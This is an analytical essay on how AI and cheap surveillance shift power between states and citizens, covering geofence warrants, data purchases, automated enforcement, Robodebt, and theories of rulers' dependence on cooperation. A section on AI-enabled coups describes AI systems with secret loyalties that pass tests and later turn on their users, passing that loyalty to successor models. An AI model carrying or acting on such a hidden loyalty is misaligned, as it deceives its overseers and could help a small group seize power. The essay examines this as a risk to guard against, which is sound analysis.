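In May 2019 a gunman robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. The police had witnesses and camera footage but no suspect. According to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the robber had seemed to be talking on a mobile phone, so the police got a geofence warrant. It ordered Google to hand over data about every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google had location records for 19 users, and after two rounds of narrowing it gave the police three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area straight afterwards. According to Alito's dissent, the evidence Chatrie tried to keep out of court could include not only the location data but also a confession and nearly $100,000 in bands signed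 by the teller.

Police couldn't have collected this data after the robbery, and nobody knows in advance which phone will matter, so someone has to be recording all of them. Criminals also gain from new technology. Conspirators once had to meet in person, where an officer could see them, until the telephone let them talk unseen. If AI helps people commit fraud or plan attacks, the police could fall behind criminals even if they face no new rules.

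Private snooping is a further reason for the state to act. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) compares AI to cheap x-ray glasses that suddenly let everyone see through walls and clothes. People could get used to the loss of privacy, line their walls with lead or ask the state to control the glasses, which would require inspectors. The essay also warns that America overreacted to the attacks of September 2001, when violence by a few people led to lasting security measures for everyone.

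Software might be less intrusive than police officers. If it discards innocent messages without anyone seeing them, fewer strangers learn people's secrets than when a detective reads a whole inbox. But this depends on the state discarding those messages, which outsiders would find hard to check.

The security case is strongest when the police want to look up one place and time after a serious crime and a judge agrees. Even then, the Court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work. The case is much weaker for reading everyone's messages all the time in search of rare plotters, because of the false alarms. The security case also doesn't require the government to hold the data. Google held the records in Chatrie's case, which put some check on the police. The officers first asked for more data on all 19 phones, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson points out that they narrowed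 the list only because Google insisted.

### How American courts have adjusted

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. But the amendment dates from 1791, and most of the hard cases are about whether a new technique counts as a search.

In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr (2011) argues that judges try to keep the balance of power between police and suspects roughly constant. They tighten the rules when technology makes evidence much easier to get, and loosen them when it makes evidence much harder to get. For example, judges required police to get a warrant before pointing a heat sensor at a house, but they let police search cars without one because cars helped criminals get away.

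Kerr claims only that judges try to restore the original balance, not that they succeed, and he doesn't think that balance was ideal. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that the theory doesn't easily explain many of the Court's cases and doesn't help with the hardest current ones. The theory is also easy to fit to a decision after the fact, because judges can adjust protection in either direction. But three cases on location tracking fit it well, and Kerr now considers it the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology", according to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*.

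In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices thought this was a search. Five thought so because the police had physically interfered with the car. Five, including one of the first group, thought that tracking someone for so long invaded his privacy even on public roads. Justice Alito, in the second group, thought four weeks was clearly too long but didn't say where the line was. The Court did not decide whether such tracking would be a search if the police didn't have to touch the car.

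The US Supreme Court answered part of that in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people lose their expectation of privacy in what they share with a business, such as a bank. By five votes to four, the Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that people can hardly live without a phone, so they don't really choose to share their movements. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, argued that bank records, which the police can get without a warrant, are just as revealing. The Court didn't rule on periods shorter than a week or on requests for every phone in an area.

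Both of those questions came up in Chatrie's case. On 29 June 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search even though they obtained only two hours of his movements. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, argued that Google's records were more precise than the ones in *Carpenter*, since they showed a phone's position to within about 20 metres every two minutes. She was less worried that the police took two hours of records than that they could have looked up any hours they liked. Her reasoning resembles Pettit's, because it concerns what officials are able to do to people. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but thought the records were Chatrie's property, like a diary.

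Alito, joined in part by Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett, dissented. He argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service and that two hours of location data reveal little. He also argued that the ruling would not help Chatrie, since courts usually admit evidence that police gather in good faith under a warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that the ruling will almost certainly not help him.

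The Court didn't decide whether this geofence warrant was valid, or whether any could be. Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects disputes over face recognition and over requests for everyone who searched for a particular phrase, an issue on which state courts already disagree. Most importantly for AI, none of the three cases settled what police may do with data once they lawfully have it. If software can combine a million harmless records into an account of someone's life, a rule about obtaining each record may not prevent most of the harm.

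The Court might also overshoot in trying to restore the old balance. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called the ruling surprising and said that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

Timing is a harder problem. Kerr thinks courts should usually wait until a technology has settled, because early rulings are likely to be mistaken. The ruling came seven years after the 2019 robbery. By July 2025 Google had moved the location records onto users' own phones, and it told the Court it could no longer answer such warrants. The ruling still matters because other companies collect locations, but courts that wait for AI to settle may wait a very long time. Kerr's alternative is for courts to make rules they expect to expire. Legislatures can also act without waiting for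 someone to bring a case.

### Buying the data

Police can sometimes avoid the warrant rule by buying data. When someone lets a weather app see her location, the app's maker may sell that information to a data broker, a company that buys personal data from many sources, combines it and resells it. The broker may then sell it to advertisers and to the government.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is supposed to stop companies from simply handing such data to officials. But Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that it covers phone, email and remote computing providers but leaves out many apps that collect personal data. It also lets covered companies share data with private buyers, who can sell it to the government. In 2020, for example, the US military paid for a tool that included location data from Muslim prayer and dating apps.

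The Fourth Amendment doesn't regulate purchases on the open market, so it was unclear whether agencies could buy data that *Carpenter* stopped them from demanding without a warrant (Rahbar 2022, *Laundering Data*). Tokson (2024) found in *Government Purchases of Private Data* that most of the government bodies that had considered the question decided they could. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, doesn't think *Carpenter* requires a warrant for buying commercial data for intelligence purposes. In March 2026, Techdirt reported that the FBI was still buying location data (*FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*). *Chatrie* didn't settle the question because it was about data that police had ordered a company to produce.

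Jake Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, compares police buying app data to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key instead of getting a warrant. Richard Resch repeats the comparison in *Surveillance for Sale*. It is a little unfair, because a landlord has no right to sell entry to a tenant's home, whereas users have usually agreed to terms that let an app share their data. Defenders of the practice can also ask why the police shouldn't be able to buy what any advertiser can.

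Both points have good answers. Kagan's opinion treats tapping "agree" on a phone as less than a real choice to share data, and the same reasoning could apply to data that the app's maker later sells. And while an advertiser can use someone's location to show her adverts, the police can use it to arrest her. AI makes the purchased data more useful, because brokers often sell it without names. The owner of a phone that spends every night at one address and every day at another is easy to identify, but an analyst once had to work these out one by one. Software can now do it for a whole city. The use of AI on bulk commercial data about Americans was one of the issues in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

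Congress could close this route. The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, a bipartisan bill, would ban agencies from buying sensitive records without due legal process. It would also require a warrant to search for Americans in messages collected under Section 702, the law on foreign surveillance. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) proposes a smaller step, in which Congress would make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses that data. Disclosure would at least let voters and courts see how large the practice is.

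A ban on government purchases of personal records would still let data brokers sell them to stalkers, insurers and foreign intelligence services. Banning all sales would protect people from those buyers as well as from the police. But it would limit the state's power over citizens by giving it more power over companies, so even libertarians who want less state surveillance may oppose it.

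## What happens when every breach of the law can be punished

Perfect enforcement means that the authorities detect and punish every breach of a law. This takes more than surveillance, so a government that can cheaply watch everyone may still punish hardly anyone. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides enforcement into three stages. Surveillance finds a possible breach, analysis establishes who did it and whether they are guilty, and action carries out the penalty. A state can automate any of these stages and leave the others to people.

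Most number-plate readers automate only detection, and somebody still has to stop the car. The American company Flock Safety has about 127,000 cameras that record the plates of passing cars, with the time and place, for police to search (Saul, 2026, *The Flock surveillance cameras debate*). City Journal reports that one police agency recorded only 72 vehicle stops after plate-reader alerts in two years, partly because its patrol officers were too busy with other calls.

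Speed cameras punish nearly every breach at one spot with very little surveillance. California's new cameras photograph a rear plate only when the driver is speeding, and they keep no record of where else the car has been, according to Streetsblog California's *The cameras we fear and the speed we ignore* (2026). So it is consistent to support speed cameras and oppose plate readers, or the other way round.

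A speed camera can enforce the law automatically because it only has to compare a car's speed with the limit. AI could automate the enforcement of rules that only a person could apply before, such as those on littering or on how a restaurant stores its food.

### What a certain fine does

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest version, a person breaks a rule when the gain is worth more to them than the expected penalty:

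expected penalty = *p* × *f*

Here *p* is the probability that the authorities catch and punish an offence, and *f* is the fine. Suppose a driver speeds 300 times a year.

| Share of offences caught | Fine | Expected penalty per offence | Expected cost of 300 offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $0.20 | $60 |
| All | $200 | $200 | $60,000 |
| All | $0.20 | $0.20 | $60 |
| All | $2 | $2 | $600 |

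The law becomes a thousand times harsher between the first row and the second, even though its text stays the same. The third row restores the old level of deterrence, though that level may have been too low. Under Becker's theory, the fine should equal the harm once catching people costs nothing, so $2 would be right if each speeding trip put about $2 of risk on everyone else.

Becker's theory also offers a reason for high fines. Catching people costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a government can save by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. If AI makes detection cheap, this reason for high fines no longer applies.

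Hardly anyone would run up a $60,000 bill, because they would slow down after the first few tickets. But if the first letter took two weeks to arrive, a driver who speeds six times a week would already owe $2,400. Instant notice would let drivers slow down before they owed that much.

### Laws written for patchy enforcement

Legislators usually write a law knowing that officials will enforce only some of it. They can set a speed limit a little low because officers ignore small breaches, and set a high fine because officers miss most of the large ones. If software then punishes every breach, the law becomes harsher in practice than legislators intended.

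In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how ready an ordinary law is to be enforced by software. They chose speeding, which ought to be easy to automate. As the Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out, it is a strict-liability offence, so a driver who went too fast is liable whatever the reason. The researchers used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to find the violations and issue mock tickets.

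For the same trip, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and Conti later wrote that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in that hour, on a route with at most two police cars and often none. The law doesn't specify how a programmer should treat a continuous stream of readings. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that programmers had to choose whether to count each reading as an offence or a whole run of them as one. At $200 a ticket, a driver who sped without a break would owe either $200 or more than $100,000, depending on that choice.

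The programmers had no legal training, so a careful government would probably do better. One group worked from a written specification that lawyers had reviewed, and its results still varied, though less. Whoever automates the law has to decide how many offences a minute of speeding contains, which a police officer never has to do. That person is more likely to be a contractor than a legislator.

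### Mercy

Late one night in suburban Pennsylvania, Saul waited at a red light with no other car in sight, lost patience and turned right. A ticket arrived a couple of weeks later. He felt that a real person "should have had to be there and spoken to me" first. The stakes are higher for someone speeding to the hospital with a sick child. American law often excuses people who break a rule to prevent something worse, but a camera doesn't record why a driver is speeding.

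This objection was stronger in 2015, when Hartzog and colleagues could assume that software always reacts to the same input in the same way. Current AI models can read a driver's explanation and weigh it in seconds, at any hour, which is more than most people get from a traffic court. Software can also have leniency built in. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of a tenth or two-tenths of a second. But somebody has to decide how lenient the software should be, and a harsh setting affects the whole country at once, not just the people on one officer's beat. Hartzog and colleagues want governments that automate one stage of enforcement to keep some inefficiency in the others, for example by having a person review what the software flags.

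### Reform through lawbreaking

Jonathon Penney, who did the Wikipedia study, and the security expert Bruce Schneier make a more ambitious argument. Penney and Schneier (2026), in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, imagine a system that notices every act of littering or jaywalking, fines people on the spot and adds it to their official record. Their argument goes roughly like this:

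1. Some laws are bad, and most people at the time don't realise it.
2. People often change their minds after seeing others break such a law without doing any harm.
3. If the state punishes every breach, or people expect it to, too few will break the law for anyone to notice.
4. So perfect enforcement would preserve bad laws.

Their examples are same-sex relationships and marijuana, which were first illegal and considered immoral, then considered moral but still illegal, and finally legal. Gallup's polling on marijuana fits this pattern. In 1969, about 4% of Americans said they had tried it and 12% wanted it legal. By 2023, those figures were about 50% and 70%.

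Correlation doesn't show which came first, since people are also more willing to try what they already approve of. And Penney and Schneier go too far in saying that progress "becomes impossible". People can argue against a law without breaking it, and they can see what happens in places that have dropped it. Some of the most effective lawbreakers wanted to be caught. The students who sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960 needed the arrests to show everyone what the law was like. Perfect enforcement wouldn't have stopped them, but it would have ended quieter lawbreaking, such as gay couples living together for decades while their neighbours got used to them.

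Patchy enforcement has also protected people who did terrible things. For generations, sheriffs and juries in the American South let lynch mobs go free, though murder was illegal in every state. A black family in Mississippi in 1920 would have been much safer if the state had punished every breach of its criminal law.

### Equal treatment

The best argument for perfect enforcement is also a liberal one. Police can stop only a few of the drivers who speed, and they don't always choose fairly. Pierson and colleagues (2020) studied nearly 100 million American traffic stops and found that black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when it is harder to see who is driving. A camera that tickets every speeding driver removes the need for police to choose.

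Punishing every breach doesn't necessarily burden everyone equally. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in Chicago's mostly black and Hispanic postcodes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Race played no part in how the cameras detected offences, but many of them stood on wide, fast roads. A flat fine also takes a larger share of a cleaner's wages than a surgeon's. Both problems are easier to measure and fix than an officer's prejudice, because where to put cameras and how much to fine people are public decisions.

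The benefit also depends on punishing every breach that is detected. If a state detects every breach but officials still choose which ones to punish, they could find an offence for anyone they dislike, because nearly everyone has broken some rule. In Pettit's terms, officials then have the power to interfere with anybody at will. Full detection with selective punishment is worse than either patchy detection or full enforcement, and a government is most likely to drift into it because detection is inexpensive and punishing everyone is unpopular. Saul cites a *Washington Post* finding that at least 50 officers have been charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, including one who allegedly tracked his estranged wife more than 700 times. A libertarian who has to live with cameras might reasonably prefer a system that fines every offender.

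### Lehman and Fox on cameras everywhere

In August 2026 Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, defended plate readers in an *Atlantic* article, *In Defense of Flock*, writing that police cameras can make criminal justice "both fairer and less punitive—if we let them". He argued that cameras help police catch criminals, which takes some of them off the streets and deters others by making arrest more certain. Forces with better tools, he said, can then be less severe.

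Lehman cites studies of ordinary cameras in a passage that Techdirt's *Area (Atlantic) Columnist Decides Now Is The Time To Start Defending Flock* quotes to mock. Crime fell by about 19% in Medellín, 25% in Stockholm's subway stations and 20% in parts of Montevideo. In China, nearly tripling the number of cameras per person cut crime by about 10%. Lehman says only that plate readers in America "probably" work.

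Even that may overstate the gains. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* re-examines the studies he relies on and finds that most of the gains disappeared under more careful analysis. One of them, a study of Buffalo, found an increase in violent crime after adjusting for the seasons. A newer working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams compares 216 places that installed Flock cameras with 3,108 that had none. It finds an 11% fall in vehicle theft and no clear effect on other property crime, which is roughly the pattern one would expect from cameras that read number plates.

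Mike Fox replied for the Cato Institute in *The Digital Panopticon* (2026). He accepts that certainty of arrest deters crime, but asks whether Lehman would like a police camera pointed at his front door, logging his parcels and when his children leave for school. He says preventing all crime would mean locking everybody up, so a free society "deliberately accepts a baseline of risk". He also gives cases in which the technology was wrong, including that of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee who spent more than five months in jail after face recognition linked her to a crime in North Dakota, where she had never been.

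The confinement argument doesn't apply to Lehman, who doesn't want to prevent every crime. He proposes a 30-day limit on keeping data, approval by supervisors, logged searches and penalties for misuse. Fox's objection that logs record abuse after it has happened is stronger. Reason points out that all of Lehman's safeguards are internal to the agency doing the searching, and would require a warrant to look up where a car was more than a day ago. In October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma became the first to rule that a Flock search violated the Fourth Amendment, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026).

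The errors are also a weaker argument against software than Fox suggests. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, has documented at least 31 cases of police stopping innocent drivers because of errors involving plate readers. According to Reason, the camera misread the plate in only about a third of them. Most of the others happened because people typed the wrong details or misunderstood an alert.

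### Would legislatures rewrite the laws?

Supporters of perfect enforcement can answer the complaint about old laws by saying that legislators would change them. Ulysses Grant made this argument in his 1869 inaugural address, saying that strict enforcement is the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. If every driver owed $60,000, the speed limit or the fine would soon change.

Traffic cameras are the best test so far of punishing every breach, and the results are mixed. *Please don't let Flock turn you against police cameras* (Fox, 2026) recounts their history. Galveston County, Texas, installed the first American plate-reading cameras 40 years ago to catch speeders. Almost everybody hated them, and they were gone within a year or two. Paradise Valley, Arizona, began using speed cameras in 1987. Collisions fell by 42%, and the town has kept the cameras. Several states have banned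 automated traffic enforcement, and since 2021 federal money has paid for it only near schools and roadworks.

So legislators did respond, but mostly by limiting the cameras rather than changing the speeding laws. California is closer to what Grant had in mind. Under its speed-camera law, AB 645, fines start at $50 for driving 11 miles an hour over the limit, much less than an ordinary speeding ticket, and there is no fine for anything slower. The law also requires cities to spend the revenue on road safety, which makes it harder for them to come to depend on the fines.

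The cases so far all concern drivers, who are most of the electorate. Grant's argument works when a law hurts enough voters, so laws that affect a small group are a much harder test of it. In 1969 perfect enforcement of the marijuana laws would have punished perhaps one adult in twenty-five, and most of the rest would have approved. Homosexual acts were a crime in every American state until Illinois repealed its law in 1961, and few legislators anywhere would have lost their seats for enforcing such laws more strictly.

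It also assumes that legislators can keep up. Nobody has a complete count of American federal crimes, though estimates run above 4,000, and states and cities have many more. A legislature could require its own vote, and a review of the penalty, before an agency automates the enforcement of any law. The people who want the software would then have to persuade the legislature, whereas Grant's approach leaves that burden on the people the software fines.

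### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of officials automating first. After a pilot in 2015, the government began using software at scale in 2016 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The software did simple arithmetic and used no AI.

People on benefits had to report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office had their annual earnings, which the software divided by 26 and treated as their income for each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$26,000 in pay averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the software would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits.

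Before Robodebt, staff who saw a mismatch like this could check with the employer. Under Robodebt, the government sent her a letter asking her to explain it, and if she couldn't find payslips that might be years old, it calculated a debt from the average. In many cases it added a 10% recovery fee. The department went from following up about 20,000 cases a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week.

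In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts.

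The government took years to correct the mistake, even though its own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law. From March 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that debts based on averages had no legal basis. The department didn't appeal, so the rulings set no precedent and helped only those claimants. It relied on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to concede a test case in the Federal Court. Refunds followed in 2020, the royal commission reported in July 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

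A better program than Robodebt would have used people's real fortnightly pay and spared the woman in the example. Such a program is possible now that Australian employers report wages to the tax office every payday. But officials kept Robodebt for more than three years after people began to complain. Its targets were mostly poor, each was disputing a separate debt, and the department could drop any single case without ending the scheme. Those conditions don't depend on the quality of the software, and they would also hold for an AI system that was wrong less often but in ways that were harder to explain.

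## Whether rulers with AI still need the cooperation of many people

Robodebt's software did work that officials used to do by hand, and officials can refuse government orders. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin for Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, and Germany's elected government fled. But senior civil servants wouldn't carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days.

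The constitution hadn't stopped Kapp. He failed because he needed many people's cooperation and didn't get it. Some writers on AI think this need has long protected people from their rulers, and that AI will reduce it:

1. Rulers need soldiers and police to enforce their orders, officials to administer them, and taxpayers to pay for everything.
2. These people can refuse, and if enough of them do, the ruler has to back down or lose power.
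3. AI can do more and more of their work.
4. So AI weakens a check on rulers that no constitution wrote down.

The need for many people's cooperation is a practical limit on rulers, though it differs from the shortage of clerks that once kept the police from reading everyone's letters. A ruler can fix a shortage of clerks with a bigger budget, but money doesn't help much if the clerks won't cooperate because they think he is a criminal.

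People refuse less often than the second premise might suggest. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion told his nearly 500 men that they were going to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the Polish town of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen accepted at first.

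Refusal to obey can also help a coup. Kapp got as far as he did because army commanders wouldn't send their soldiers against the rebels. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. If so, refusal works best as a check on rulers who already look weak. It probably still matters a lot, because rulers may avoid giving orders that they expect people to disobey, and historians can't count orders that were never given.

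### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory tries to explain how a ruler's need for support affects everyone else. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set it out most fully in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by the same four, defines the selectorate (S) as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a fair two-candidate election, S is the electorate and W is about half of it, while in a military dictatorship W might be a few dozen officers.

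Leaders can reward their supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods that everyone enjoys. Suppose the leader of a country of 50 million people has $1 billion to spend, and that spending it on hospitals would be worth $100 to each person.

| Winning coalition | Cash for each supporter | Value of hospitals to each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
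| 100,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 10 million | $100 | $100 |
| 20 million | $50 | $100 |

A leader who needs fewer than 10 million supporters does better by giving them cash than by funding hospitals worth $5 billion to the country. If AI cuts the number of people a dictator needs from 100,000 to 10,000, he can pay each of them ten times as much with the same money. They also have more reason to stay loyal, because a defector is less likely to get a place in a rival's coalition. In a party of a million members, the chance is about one in ten if a leader needs 100,000 of them and one in a hundred if a leader needs 10,000.

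A review of the book from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, found that its statistics hold up well overall, though some questions of interpretation remain and the political variables were hard to define. The theory also assumes that supporters care only about what they get, so it has trouble explaining people like the German civil servants who defied Kapp though they had little to gain.

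AI affects democracies differently, because their voting rules determine how many supporters a leader needs. A president who needed 70 million votes before AI still needs about 70 million. The danger is that AI might let a president stay in office after losing an election. The president would then need the support of only the people who keep the software running, instead of half the voters.

### Living off something other than taxpayers

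A government needs the people who fund it. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model a leader who fears a revolution. She can suppress things that help rebels organise, such as freedom of assembly, or try to satisfy people with more public goods. The model implies that her choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. One reason is that people who can't meet or share information freely are less productive, so suppression reduces revenue more when that revenue comes from their work.

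Governments that get most of their money from a resource such as oil are called rentier states. Many of them do worse than other countries at raising ordinary people's living standards, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine predict in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could have a similar effect on rich countries. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI did nearly all the work, schools and welfare would no longer pay for themselves, so governments would have less reason to fund them. They argue that AI could be worse than oil because it would also replace people in the army and the bureaucracy and would never run out.

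Drago and Laine suggest judging whether the curse is taking hold by the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies and other big firms. They would conclude that it is if that share reached levels like those of oil, which supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% in the average OECD country.

Oil wealth has not always been a curse. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014 and had each been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

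Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they see a threat to their rule. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, during a rebellion in the south of the country. Oman's example is therefore less reassuring about rulers with AI than it looks, because AI that could find and defeat rebels cheaply would remove the threat.

Norway is a more hopeful example. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. Other scholars doubt that there is much of a curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over very long periods and found no general tendency for them to become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources.

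Drago and Laine also mention votes but seem to underrate them. Retired people earn little for a government to tax, yet Social Security and Medicare take up about a third of American federal spending, partly because retired people vote. So as long as elections are fair, people can do well under a government that makes no money from them. The intelligence curse is much more frightening in a country without fair elections, or in one where AI helps to end them.

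### Losing influence without a coup

Voters could also keep the vote but lose most of their influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve people partly because people vote and partly because states depend on their labour. They think this dependence may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state without it. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

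Kulveit and colleagues fear that citizens could lose their influence over the state without anyone intending it. For example, a government might replace some officials with AI because it is cheaper, and some soldiers because a rival country has done so. AI companies might come to pay most of the taxes and lobby the government, and laws drafted with AI might become too complicated for most people to use or challenge. Meanwhile, crime and petty corruption may fall, and public services may improve. Citizens would have few complaints until the state refused them something they wanted, and by then strikes and protests might have little effect.

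*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like this one, points out that they assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But those people would start with plenty of influence and could use it to slow that progress. American dockworkers went on strike in October 2024 partly over automation, and they won limits on it in their next contract. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that whoever slows down loses out to competitors. Dockworkers are less exposed to that pressure than accountants and programmers because a port can't easily move abroad.

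### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

A coup is a quicker route. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors.

**AI loyal to one leader.** A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Kapp would not have faced resistance from the civil service if it had been software that took his orders. Singh's account of coups suggests a further advantage, since software with a fixed loyalty won't wait to see who is winning.

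**Secret loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve everyone while serving one person. Someone at the company that trains it could build in this loyalty, and the model could pass it on if it helps build its successors. The army might buy thousands of drones that pass every test and later turn against it. Davidson et al. note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a small share of the drones might be enough.

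A few people might control much more capable AI than anyone else has, for example because they run the leading company and haven't released its newest model. They could use it to plan, hack into rivals' systems and design weapons. The people whose job is to stop them would have to rely on weaker models.

Loyalty to one leader is the easiest of these to notice, because replacing an army takes years and a legislature has to pay for it. A secret loyalty would be much harder to notice, and exclusive access can arise without anyone planning a coup. No coup has happened this way yet, so these are claims about what capable AI would make possible. The paper's argument doesn't depend on a coup being likely, because a small chance of losing a democracy for good is worth a lot of effort to avoid.

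### What surveillance did in China

The best evidence that technology like this can protect a ruler comes from China and concerns simpler systems. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 9,267 episodes of local unrest that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for face recognition. When an area's unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

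Unrest and purchases might both rise in fast-growing places, for example. So Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the part of the unrest that could be predicted from local weather, such as thunder, which affects whether people come out to protest. This estimate was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because police buy face recognition where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings people onto the streets, and found that it had less effect where the police had already bought more face recognition. The effect was about a quarter smaller with one standard deviation more face recognition, and about half as large with one standard deviation more face recognition and cameras combined. Cameras alone didn't reduce it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals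 and schools, didn't either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the test it was significant only at the 10% level.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) studies an earlier system, the Golden Shield, which linked police databases to identity scanners in places like hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If someone on a watch list booked a train to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Xu's theory is that a dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy people has to keep everyone content with welfare and public services. Once he can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

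The data fit this theory fairly well. Xu compared counties whose systems were complete by 2005 with other counties, before and after that date. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by between 3.6% and 11.6% more in the first group, depending on the method. Their security budgets rose by about 29 million yuan more per county than elsewhere, and their welfare budgets by about 31 million yuan less. A later phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, which then arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year each, nearly doubling the number otherwise expected, since the average was 0.13. But the list of prisoners is incomplete, and the gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most of the dissidents by then, or that the rest had learned to hide.

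Both studies suggest that surveillance makes rulers less dependent on the public's goodwill, but the evidence that it reduces their need for police is weaker. The Golden Shield increased police spending, and after software spotted the petitioner, an officer still had to go to the station. Only one result in *AI-tocracy* suggests that rulers need fewer police. A year after buying face recognition, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

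Neither study can show whether AI could replace the officers altogether. The systems in them could recognise a face or match a name, but they couldn't run a tax office or write an arrest report. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI "yet". Both studies also cover only China, which has no competitive national elections, so officials didn't have to worry that voters would punish them for cutting welfare.

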